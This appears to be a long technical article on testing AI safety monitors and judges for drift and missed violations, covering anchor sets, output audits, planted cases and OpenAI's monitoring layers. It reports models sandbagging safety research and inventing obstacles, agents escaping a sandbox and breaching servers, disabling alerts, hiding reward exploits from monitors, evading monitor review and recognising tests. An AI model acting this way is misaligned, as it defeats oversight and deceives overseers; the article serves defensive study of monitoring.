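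Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows detection. Suppose the gaps alternated between 0.40 and 0.60 before the change and between 0.35 and 0.55 after it. With the same bet, each pair of anchors now multiplies the stake by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, and the alarm goes off after 59 anchors.

Betting the maximum also shrinks the stake while nothing is wrong. Before the change, each pair of anchors multiplied the stake by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 200 anchors without a change, the stake would be 0.017, and a later change would take 111 anchors to detect instead of 59. Li's method reduces these losses by basing each bet on the earlier gaps, so the bets stay small until the gaps start to move in one direction.

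Shin and colleagues deal with late changes by starting a new e-process at every observation, so the one that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. They then either add up the stakes or use a CUSUM-style rule. Their guarantee limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance that one ever occurs, which is probably more useful for a monitor that will run for years. With an alarm level of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. When they tried the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

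Tests that allow checking at any time are less sensitive than a single planned test. In the reading-app simulation, when the app had a small real effect, one e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils, while a single test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. With 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected it in 92%. E-processes had a false-positive rate of about 2% in this simulation, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) likewise found rates below 5% in simulated surveys with a check after every 10 respondents.

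### A monitor for stated probabilities

Valentin constructs the bet from two competing probabilities, one assuming no change and one assuming the failure the test is meant to detect. The same construction works for recall. Suppose the baseline recall is 90% and the deployer wants to detect a fall to 80%. Each violation the monitor catches multiplies the stake by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, and each one it misses multiplies it by 0.20/0.10, or 2. If recall has fallen to 80%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 violations.

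If recall falls only to 86%, however, the gains from missed violations no longer make up for the losses from caught ones, so the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. Valentin warns that a poorly chosen alternative can delay or prevent detection. One remedy is to run separate bets for falls to 80% and 86% and average the two stakes, since an average of fair bets is also fair.

Valentin tested the method on a simulated robot that estimated its own position. The robot drifted slightly as it moved, but its tracking software assumed no drift, so the stated uncertainty could be too small. At each of 500 steps, the monitor checked whether the true position was inside a 90% interval. With an alarm level of 20, it raised an alarm in none of 20 runs with half the standard drift, 3 of 20 with the standard drift and 9 of 20 with double the standard drift, so it missed the largest drift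 in more than half of the runs.

### Has the judge changed or the system?

If a strong judge grades a sample of live outputs and the average score falls, the monitored system may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher. A deployer that guesses wrong may roll back a system that was working well or dismiss a real decline as a problem with the judge. Li's June 2026 preprint uses two alarm processes to tell these cases apart. Its judges grade answer quality rather than look for violations, but the same design could work for safety scores.

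The main process monitors live outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a strong judge scores a sample, usually 30% in Li's tests, which the process uses to correct the cheap judge's scores. The process keeps a separate stake for each combination of topic and criterion, and tests whether quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. When Li simulated a mild decline in a single topic, the version with separate stakes detected it in about 72% of runs, while a version that pooled the topics never did.

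The anchor process checks the strong judge for drift. After every fifth live output, the current judge scores one of 200 anchor items, chosen at random. A decline in the monitored system cannot affect these items or their human labels, so a lasting shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

A harsher judge lowers the scores of live outputs as well as anchors, so the main process may raise an alarm first. Li's rule therefore allows extra time, called the guard window, for an anchor alarm. If the anchor process raises an alarm before the main process, or within the guard window after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the main process has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is that the system changed.

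Li tested the method on two datasets of 1,498 items each. In HelpSteer2, people had rated an AI assistant's responses on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. In TL;DR, they had rated summaries on four criteria. Each condition usually had 60 simulated runs of 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the 300th output. Li allowed each process a 10% chance of a false alarm.

The original strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li tested two real changes to it, which had these effects on the average score for each criterion:

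| Change to the judge | Shift on HelpSteer2 | Shift on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.008 to +0.072 | +0.031 to +0.071 |
| Same model with a stricter prompt | −0.152 to +0.025 | −0.230 to −0.097 |

Li calls the replacement a silent version change, but it was also a switch to a smaller model. The stricter prompt told the judge to penalise every error it noticed and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

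### What Li found

Li compared the anchor process, which is an e-process, with what the paper describes as standard practice, a z-test on a rolling window of recent scores, repeated after every new score. On HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs and the anchor process in 3%. On TL;DR, the rates were 67% and 3%.

A Page–Hinkley detector, whose threshold Li had tuned on 60 streams without a change, had a lower false-alarm rate, 8% on HelpSteer2. But it detected the new model in only 8% of runs there, no more often than it raised false alarms. On TL;DR it detected the new model in 40% of runs.

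How often the e-process detected the new model depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them:

| Anchor items | Scoring rate | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 outputs | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | One per 8 outputs | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| 200 | One per 5 outputs | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

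The low figure for 50 anchors is not surprising. At one anchor per 20 outputs, the judge scores only 45 anchors between the change and the end of the run. The largest shift on HelpSteer2 was 0.072, which moves the gap by 0.036. With a baseline of 0.50, no noise and the largest allowed bet, the stake would still take 67 anchors to reach 100, which is more than the 45 available.

With 200 anchors, the e-process typically took 498 outputs after the change to detect the new model on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The z-test took only 130 and 168 when it did detect the change, but it raises so many false alarms that its detections are hard to trust.

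The stricter prompt was a better test of attribution because it lowered most scores, which could make the system look worse. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 outputs. A window of 150 reduced this to 18, and a window of 300 reduced it to 10, so 110 of the 120 verdicts were correct. On TL;DR the prompt lowered scores further, which made the judge's change easier to detect. There the number of wrong verdicts fell from 5 to 1 and then to 0, so the longest window gave 120 correct verdicts out of 120. (The abstract gives this result as 240 out of 240, but the results table has only 120 runs.)

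In half of these 120 runs, the system had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, on the grounds that nobody should trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. So in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2, the system had got worse and the verdict did not show it. After a "judge" verdict, the deployer still has to find out whether the system is working properly, for example by having people or a newly tested judge rescore the recent outputs.

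Using too few anchors can lead to a wrong verdict as well as a missed change. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the system unchanged. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs with 50 anchors (one per 20 outputs), but in none with 200 anchors (one per 5 outputs). The main process was the same in both cases, but with sparse anchors its alarm usually came before enough anchors had been scored to detect the judge's change. A deployer who has the strong judge score more live outputs may therefore also need to score anchors more often.

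The method was worse at detecting a decline in the system itself. When only the system got worse, the method gave the correct verdict in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the other runs, it raised no alarm. The full setup, with 200 anchors, cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output.

### What the anchors can miss

The anchor process tests for a shift in the average gap, but a judge can change many of its scores without moving the average much. When the new model replaced the old one, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, yet 30% of the items got a different score. If correctness had been the only criterion to change, the process would have needed 578 anchors to raise an alarm, even without noise, given a baseline of 0.50 and the largest bet. A safety judge could miss 15 more violations and wrongly flag 15 more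 acceptable outputs without changing the average.

The anchor process also pools all topics, so if a judge became 0.10 harsher on one of six equally common topics, the average would shift by about 0.017. The alarm in the noise-free example would then take 279 anchors instead of 49.

Li's main process looks only for falling quality, so a judge that becomes more lenient cannot trigger it. The new model raised nearly all the average scores, so the absence of false alarms about the system after that change is weak evidence for the method, as Li acknowledges. A more lenient judge can also hide a real decline. If quality falls by 0.07 and the judge becomes 0.07 more lenient, the live scores stay the same. The anchors can still reveal that the judge has changed, because Li tests them for both higher and lower scores. A safety deployer also needs to test for both, since a more lenient judge may start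 to approve the violations that the monitor misses.

The experiments were also simpler than live use in some ways. All the judges were Gemini models, and judges from other providers might change in ways that are harder to detect. The change always came after 60 anchors at the main scoring rate, so the tests do not show how the method would respond after months without a change. If each bet depends on the average of all earlier gaps, a long quiet period could make the bets grow too slowly.

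Li also collected each version's scores once and reused them in every run, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score and the baseline was exact. Ayyagari's repeated runs showed that real judges can change their verdicts by chance. A baseline from one run will therefore be slightly wrong, and a sensitive test that runs long enough will eventually mistake that error for drift. This might not take long in the running example, which would produce 20,000 anchor scores a day at one anchor per five outputs. Averaging several baseline runs would help. So would testing for a shift larger than some small margin, which Li's main process already does.

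Frozen labels can also become outdated. If the deployer updates the judge's prompt to match a new policy, the anchor process may raise an alarm about an intended change. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

### Narrowing down the cause

After an alarm, the deployer can have the judge score all the anchors at once, then compare each score with its baseline. At Li's prices, scoring 200 anchors costs about 31 cents. The comparison can reveal changes that cancel out in the average, such as those in the correctness scores on HelpSteer2. It can also show whether the changes are concentrated in one topic, if the set has enough items on that topic.

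Li's verdicts cover only the monitored system and the strong judge, but the cheap monitor can change too. To check it, the deployer can run it on the same anchors. The combined results suggest where to look first:

| Monitor's scores on the anchors | Strong judge's scores on the anchors | Live results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Changed or unchanged | The monitor's model, prompt, parser or other settings |
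| Unchanged | Changed | Changed or unchanged | The judge's model or prompt |
| Changed | Changed | Changed or unchanged | Anything they share, such as a provider or the code that supplies the text |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | The traffic or the monitored system |

These are only starting points, because several things can change at once. Even if results on the anchors are unchanged, results may have changed on kinds of output the anchors don't include.

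*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses live data to estimate the probability of four possibilities: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in how inputs relate to the correct labels, and a change that affects only one subgroup. The estimates use shifts in the model's internal representations, its uncertainty and, when labels are available, its score calibration. This could help with the last row of the table, where the anchors can't distinguish the causes. But the software learns what each kind of drift looks like from artificial examples, so it may misclassify a real change that doesn't resemble them.

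## Finding what the monitor misses in live use

A reference set contains only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to include, so a monitor can pass every test on it and still miss something new. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of such a case. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks. The model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most of the sessions the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't behaved this way, so a reference set built from its outputs would have had no examples of the behavior.

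To find misses like these, someone has to review outputs that the monitor passed. A deployer can also send known violations through the live system and see what happens to them. This tests parts of the system that a reference set does not.

### Why reviewing flags is not enough

Many deployers have people check the monitor's flags. Their verdicts give its precision, the share of flags that are real violations. In the running example, precision is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. Reviewing more flags can't measure recall, because recall also depends on the violations the monitor missed. Precision can even rise while recall falls. If somebody raises the threshold and the monitor then produces 60 true flags and 300 false ones a day, precision doubles to 16.7% and recall drops from 90% to 60%. The reviewers would spend less time on false alarms but couldn't tell that the monitor was missing 30 more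 violations a day.

### Auditing passed outputs

The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the outputs the monitor passed. The healthy monitor in the example passes 98,911 outputs a day, so a 5% sample is about 4,950. The table gives the average results.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 45% | Recall 90%, half as many violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations per day | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Misses in the 5% sample, per day | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
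| Misses in the 5% sample, per week | 3.5 | 19 | 1.75 |
| True flags per week | 630 | 315 | 315 |

The reviewers who check flags find 315 real violations a week in both of the last two columns, but the audit shows a clear difference, with about 19 misses a week in one and 2 in the other.

A single day's audit is too small to rely on. If the team raised an alarm whenever a day's sample contained three or more misses, it would detect the monitor with halved recall on only about half of days. With a week's samples, the team could set the limit at nine. If misses are independent, the healthy monitor would reach nine in about 1% of weeks, and the degraded one would stay below nine in about 0.3%. Misses aren't always independent, because one user may produce forty similar violations in an afternoon. Counting such a burst once and recording its size separately is safer.

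The audit also gives an estimate of recall if people have checked the flags as well. Suppose a week's audit of 5% of passed outputs finds 4 misses, which implies about 80 misses among all passed outputs. If reviewers confirm 630 true flags that week, estimated recall is 630 out of 710, or 89%, with a 95% interval from about 75% to 97%. If the audit instead finds 19 misses and reviewers confirm 315 true flags, estimated recall is 45%, with an interval from about 35% to 58%. The first interval is too wide to show whether recall meets a requirement of 85%, but the second is far enough below 85% to leave little doubt that the monitor has failed.

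A small audit can find no violations even when the monitor misses many. If reviewers read 3,000 passed outputs and find no violations, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. That rate would mean 99 misses in a day's traffic, so with 90 true flags, recall could be as low as 48%. To support a recall of at least 85%, reviewers would have to read about 18,700 passed outputs without finding a miss, but even the healthy monitor would have at least one miss in 85% of samples that large.

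Few teams can read a 5% sample, which takes more than 80 hours of work a day at one minute per output. In practice a more capable model does most of the reading, and people check what it marks and some of what it doesn't. The model's errors then affect the result. If it recognises 80% of the monitor's misses, it would find 2.8 a week instead of 3.5 for the healthy monitor, and about 15 instead of 19 for the degraded one. It may also overlook the same outputs as the monitor. As with the reference set, reviewers should not see the monitor's scores.

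The sample should come from the records of the system that serves the outputs, because the monitor's log leaves out outputs that bypassed the monitor. Diario TI describes how outputs could bypass OpenAI's internal monitor. When METR and Redwood Research tested the monitor in the summer of 2026, it began a review only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept acting could postpone its review indefinitely. Two client-controlled request headers could also switch off monitoring of new agents. METR and Redwood tested the version in use up to 21 July and did not assess later changes.

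Even a well-drawn random sample will miss some violations. If a dangerous kind occurs once a week and the monitor always misses it, a 5% audit will include one about every twenty weeks. Other violations are hard to recognise in a single output. Astra's poor work on safety research could look like an ordinary failed task to someone who read one session. OpenAI confirmed the pattern by comparing matched tasks in a coding evaluation. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. One OpenAI researcher cautions that there is no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model may find such tasks sketchy but not want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, an auditor would have needed both sets of tasks to see the difference.

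### Weighted sampling

Most outputs the monitor passes are plainly harmless, so reviewers checking a uniform sample spend nearly all their time on harmless outputs. Weighted sampling gives some outputs a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this by counting each miss as 1 divided by its output's chance of selection.

Suppose the 5,000 passed outputs with the highest scores contain 7 of the day's 10 misses, and the other 93,911 contain 3. The team reviews 2,500 outputs from each group. To estimate the day's total, it counts each miss found in the high-scoring group as 2 and each miss found in the low-scoring group as about 38. The reviewers find 3.6 misses a day on average, compared with 0.5 from a uniform sample of the same size.

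The estimate of the total improves much less. Its standard deviation falls from 13.7 misses a day to 10.8, because a single miss in the low-scoring group still adds 38 to the estimate. Reviewing 1,250 high-scoring outputs and 3,750 low-scoring ones would bring the standard deviation just below 10, but reviewers would find only about 1.9 misses a day. Concentrating on high scores is therefore better for collecting retraining examples than for measuring recall, which is more precise when reviews are spread more widely.

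Every output the monitor passes needs some chance of being selected for audit, because a monitor that has failed badly may give violations very low scores, and an audit of only the outputs just below the threshold would find none of them. Sampling weights can also depend on factors other than the score. It makes sense to sample more heavily from outputs for new customers, outputs that involve a newly added tool, and conversations that a user complained about.

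### Correcting the violation rate

Deployers also use monitors to estimate how often the monitored system misbehaves, but the raw flag rate is a poor estimate. In the example, it is 1.089%, more than ten times the true violation rate of 0.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in research where a language model marks answers as correct or incorrect. It shows that the raw share of "correct" verdicts is too high when the true share is low, and too low when the true share is high. For a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the switch from too high to too low comes at a true share of 75%. For the example's monitor, which detects violations rather than correct answers, it comes at about 9%, so the flag rate will overstate any violation rate below that.

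The remedy they adopt is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is another name for the true-negative rate, which is 99% here. The formula removes the false flags that the monitor would be expected to raise, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed violations. The healthy monitor gives

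(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

which is exactly the true rate. But the deployer has to supply the recall and the specificity, and will usually take them from the last test. The next table shows what happens if they have changed since then. In all three rows the true violation rate is 0.10%.

| Situation | Flag rate | Estimate with the old recall and specificity | Estimate with the current ones |
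|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy monitor | 1.089% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Recall falls to 45% | 1.044% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Recall falls to 45%, false-positive rate rises to 1.045% | 1.089% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In the second row, the monitor has lost half its recall, so the monitored system appears to have become twice as safe. A team that had just released a new version of the system would probably credit that version. In the third row, the estimate is correct only because the two errors cancel out.

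The same mistake can distort a comparison between two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. It recommends reporting confidence intervals for the judge's (here, the monitor's) recall, specificity and *J*, which is the sum of the two minus one. If *J* clearly differs between two models, a shared correction is hard to defend. In the example, *J* would fall from 0.89 to 0.44 if the monitor caught only 45% of a new system's violations, and using the old value would halve the estimate of the new system's violation rate. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

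When violations are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 0.9% but the correction used 1%, the monitor would raise 989 flags and the estimated violation rate would be below zero. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval, cut off at 0 and 1, that accounts for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the monitor's error rates. With a reference set of 200 violations and 10,000 acceptable outputs, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0 to about 0.3%, which is too wide to distinguish a violation rate of 0.10% from one of 0.05% or 0.20%.

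Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the acceptable items. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten items of each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind would shorten the interval most. Here that means more acceptable outputs. A deployer measuring recall would need more violations instead.

If people review every flag, the deployer can avoid the false-positive problem with a simpler calculation, dividing the number of confirmed violations by the monitor's recall. With 90 confirmed violations a day and a recall of 0.90, the estimate is 100 violations a day. But this still relies on a recall value measured earlier. If recall has since halved to 0.45, reviewers confirm only 45 of the 100 violations, and the estimate falls to 50.

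Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can remain unbiased when the test and calibration data come from different distributions, while some other methods become biased. The estimate is therefore useful when the share of violations in the reference set differs from the share in live traffic. It doesn't protect against drift, because the formula is correct only if it uses the current monitor's recall and specificity on current traffic.

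### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

Prediction-powered inference avoids stored error rates by measuring the machine's errors on a fresh sample. A model scores all the outputs, people label a random few of them, and the deployer calculates

estimate = average machine score on all outputs + average of (human label − machine score) on the labelled sample

The second average corrects for the model's errors. Suppose the deployer wants to know what share of outputs contain an unsupported factual claim, a milder and more common violation than those in the running example. A judge marks 6% of 100,000 outputs. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 80 violations, while the judge marked 55 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate was 2.5 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all outputs is 6% + 2.5%, or 8.5%.

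The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 8%, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the judge missed 30 of the 80 violations and wrongly marked 5 other outputs as violations, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 2,100 labels.

Now suppose the judge becomes more lenient and marks only 3% of outputs. On a new labelled sample, people again find violations in about 8% and the judge marks about 3%. The correction grows to about 5 points, so the estimate stays near 8%. The estimate becomes less precise, but the judge's drift doesn't make the system look safer.

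The method works less well when violations are rare. Suppose the monitor in the running example passes 98,911 outputs in a day, 10 of which are misses. A judge reads all of them, and people label a random 5,000. The labels alone estimate the number of misses with a standard deviation of 13.7. If the judge recognises 9 of the 10 misses and wrongly marks 3 acceptable outputs, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.7. But if it wrongly marks 51 acceptable outputs, the standard deviation is 31, much worse than with the labels alone, even though that is a false-positive rate of only 0.05%. For the judge to help, its mistakes have to be rarer than the violations, or the deployer has to give its scores less weight in the formula.

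The deployer must also draw the labelled sample at random from the traffic it wants to measure. Lee and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference can have lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, but they warn that existing methods can become biased if the labelled items come from a different distribution. The deployer therefore can't rely on old reference items, even if their labels are perfect.

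### Planted cases

Because misses are rare, an audit has to review many more items than a test with planted cases. If the deployer plants 20 cases, a healthy monitor with 90% recall catches 18 on average, and one with half that recall catches 9. If recall were still 90%, the chance of catching 9 or fewer would be below one in a million.

The deployer could therefore investigate whenever the monitor catches 14 or fewer. This threshold would cause a false alarm in about 1% of tests and miss a drop in recall to 45% in less than 1%. Smaller drops are harder to detect, because a monitor with 80% recall would catch 14 or fewer in only about 20% of tests.

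These figures assume that planted cases are as hard to catch as real violations. Suppose that half of the real violations now come from a new kind of attack, and that the monitor catches 20% of these and 95% of the older kinds. Its recall in live use is 57.5%, but it will still catch about 95% of the planted cases if they all come from past incidents. When the monitor catches nearly all planted cases but the audit suggests a much lower recall, the planted cases are too easy. The deployer can replace them with violations that the audit found the monitor had missed, after changing the details.

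Deployers can also search for new kinds of violation. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI gives "auditor agents" large amounts of computing power to explore ways a model might misbehave. The agents alter the task or its environment, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then tests whether its safeguards would still detect and contain such failures. This method can find failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, but only those the agents manage to provoke.

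Airport security has long used planted cases, a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports the object, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. The test runs during ordinary shifts and covers the screener as well as the machine. However, screeners who see the same pictures often enough may learn to recognise them, in which case their detection rate for artificial threats no longer applies to real ones.

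Recognition of tests is a larger problem with language models. If the deployer inserts a finished output into the stream, the monitor may detect signs of a test, such as an old date, a made-up company name or a customer number that appears nowhere else. If the deployer instead asks the monitored system to carry out an attack, or puts it in a situation that invites one, that system may detect the test and act differently. It may also write in its chain of thought that this might be a test, and the monitor can read that.

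The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that one model, when asked whether it was in a test, recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. A test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI says that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Still, a deployer can't assume that recognised tests make a system look better than it is. In an OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, trying to work out what a test is looking for) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

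Real traffic provides more convincing material. OpenAI researchers developed deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next response in real conversations users had with an older one. The Decoder reports that they tried it on about 1.3 million conversations. When a misbehaviour became significantly more or less common between versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. It also found a new kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and told users it had searched the web.

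A deployer could build planted cases by replacing the last response in a real conversation with a violation that a specialist wrote. Conversations in which an agent uses tools are harder to imitate because a language model has to simulate the tools' replies. OpenAI acknowledges that errors in those replies can reveal that the environment is artificial.

The deployer also has to remove planted cases from the violation statistics and from future training data, and make sure that a planted set of weapon instructions never reaches a real user. If left in the statistics, 20 planted cases a day would add 18 true flags to the healthy monitor's 90 and make the system look worse than it is.

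### Following the alert to a person

A planted case should run until a named person has responded to the alert. Suppose a violation has to pass through a first monitor, a second model, an automated investigation and a human responder, and each passes on 90% of the real violations it receives. Only about 66% of violations then lead to a response, even though each step scores 90% when tested separately.

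OpenAI reports that one of its agents disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to include monitoring notifications.

The deployer should record the time at each step and plant some cases at night and at weekends. Where a company has limited alerts to working hours, as OpenAI has for much of its traffic, a case flagged late on Friday may wait until Monday for review. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Planted cases could also test that safeguard.

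### How OpenAI checks its monitors

OpenAI's post of 29 October 2026 describes how it combines these methods in its internal monitoring. According to NDTV Profit, the system has four layers. Activation probes screen the traffic first, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A model-based reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive workloads, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether a person should be alerted.

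OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass. According to Diario TI, it does so because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. This audit helps measure the probes' performance but adds little protection, since 95% of what they miss never reaches the reviewer. If the probes caught 90% of violations, the sample would raise the share that reaches the reviewer only to 90.5%. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the reviewer also sees violations there that the probes would have missed.

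OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also lists audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming among its methods. The best-known test replays an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour past its strengthened monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident.

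That result is encouraging, and 30 hours would have given responders plenty of time. But Diario TI points out that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring after this incident, so the replay resembles a test on training data. The replay also covered only one incident, and a monitor that catches just 5% of such incidents would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching it.

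The replay also does not test for the failure that occurred in July. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal evaluations where OpenAI did not have its misalignment monitors switched on, so better detection would not have helped there. The replay shows how the current monitors respond to a record of the incident, but a separate check has to establish that they would receive that record.

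A live case from September is stronger evidence in some respects, because nobody had planned it and the alert reached a human. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. However, a violation that the monitors caught can't show how many others they missed. Detection rates could, but according to Diario TI the post gives none. The number of misses in the 5% sample would be more informative than its size, which is public.

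How a developer uses flagged outputs can affect how many violations its monitors miss. If a model receives less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training. The same caution makes sense for misses that an audit uncovers. A developer can use them to improve the monitor, but using them to penalise the monitored system may make later violations harder to find.

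Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every internal deployment context or that they would detect a rogue internal deployment. Evaluators with that access could draw their own sample of outputs the monitors passed and plant cases that the monitoring team has never seen.

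## What a monitor can and cannot detect about itself

Human labels are slow and expensive, while a second verdict from the cheap monitor costs about a fiftieth of a cent at the prices in *Who Drifted*. Having the monitor check itself, or having another model check it, can reveal faults, but only those that the check does not share with the monitor. The table lists five common checks, from the least independent to the most.

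| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same query | Verdicts that change by chance | Any mistake the monitor makes every time |
| Ask the monitor to review its own verdict | Slips, such as an overlooked paragraph | Mistakes that come from the same misunderstanding; leniency towards its earlier answer |
| Watch its scores or internal state | Changes in traffic that alter those numbers; errors like the ones in labelled examples | Errors that leave the numbers unchanged |
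| Use another model of the same family | Faults of one version or one size of model | Blind spots that the family shares |
| Use a model from another family | Faults that come from one developer's training | Errors common to most language models; a vague policy or a shortened text that both models read |

### Asking the same monitor again

A monitor can have a recall of 90% in two ways. It might have a 90% chance of flagging any violation each time it reads it. Or it might always flag 90 out of 100 violations and never flag the other 10, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly.

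Repeating the queries shows whether a monitor's misses are random or stable. In the random case, two runs differ on 18 violations on average, and flagging anything that at least one of three runs flags would raise recall to 99.9%. In the stable case, the runs never differ, and recall stays at 90% regardless of the number of runs. Real monitors are somewhere in between. The flip rates of 0.13% to 9.7% that Ayyagari measured cover only the random part of a judge's errors, so a low rate is not evidence that the judge is right. If an update cut recall to 45% and the monitor missed the same 55 violations every time, repeated runs would still be perfectly consistent.

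Some teams take a majority vote over several runs or several wordings of the prompt. Varying the wording can also expose a verdict that depends on an incidental phrase. But a vote can't correct a mistake that every wording produces. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises pipelines that rely on such votes without modelling the judge's uncertainty, and instead builds the judge's recall and false-positive rate into the estimate.

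A monitor asked to review its own verdict may notice something it overlooked, but models can be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested for this leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by having each model rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the other versions, it appeared as something the model had written, either in its previous message or in the same message as the rating.

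One task was to fix real software issues, with automated tests to check whether each fix worked. When a model rated its own fixes in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated each fix in its next message, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same message as the fix. The ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones.

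The effect was larger in some of the safety tests. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

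An ordinary reference set could miss a monitor's poorer performance on its own actions, because stored test outputs usually come from another source. The monitor would do well on those outputs and worse on its own actions in live use. When a model rated another model's fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the fixes appeared in the position of the rater's own earlier message. Telling the model that it had written the code usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of 10.

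Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and their models rated actions rather than earlier verdicts. But a monitor that reviews its own verdict in the same conversation is in a similar position. A 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues, which Khullar and colleagues cite, is closer to that case. It found that models corrected errors from an outside source but failed to correct identical errors in their own outputs.

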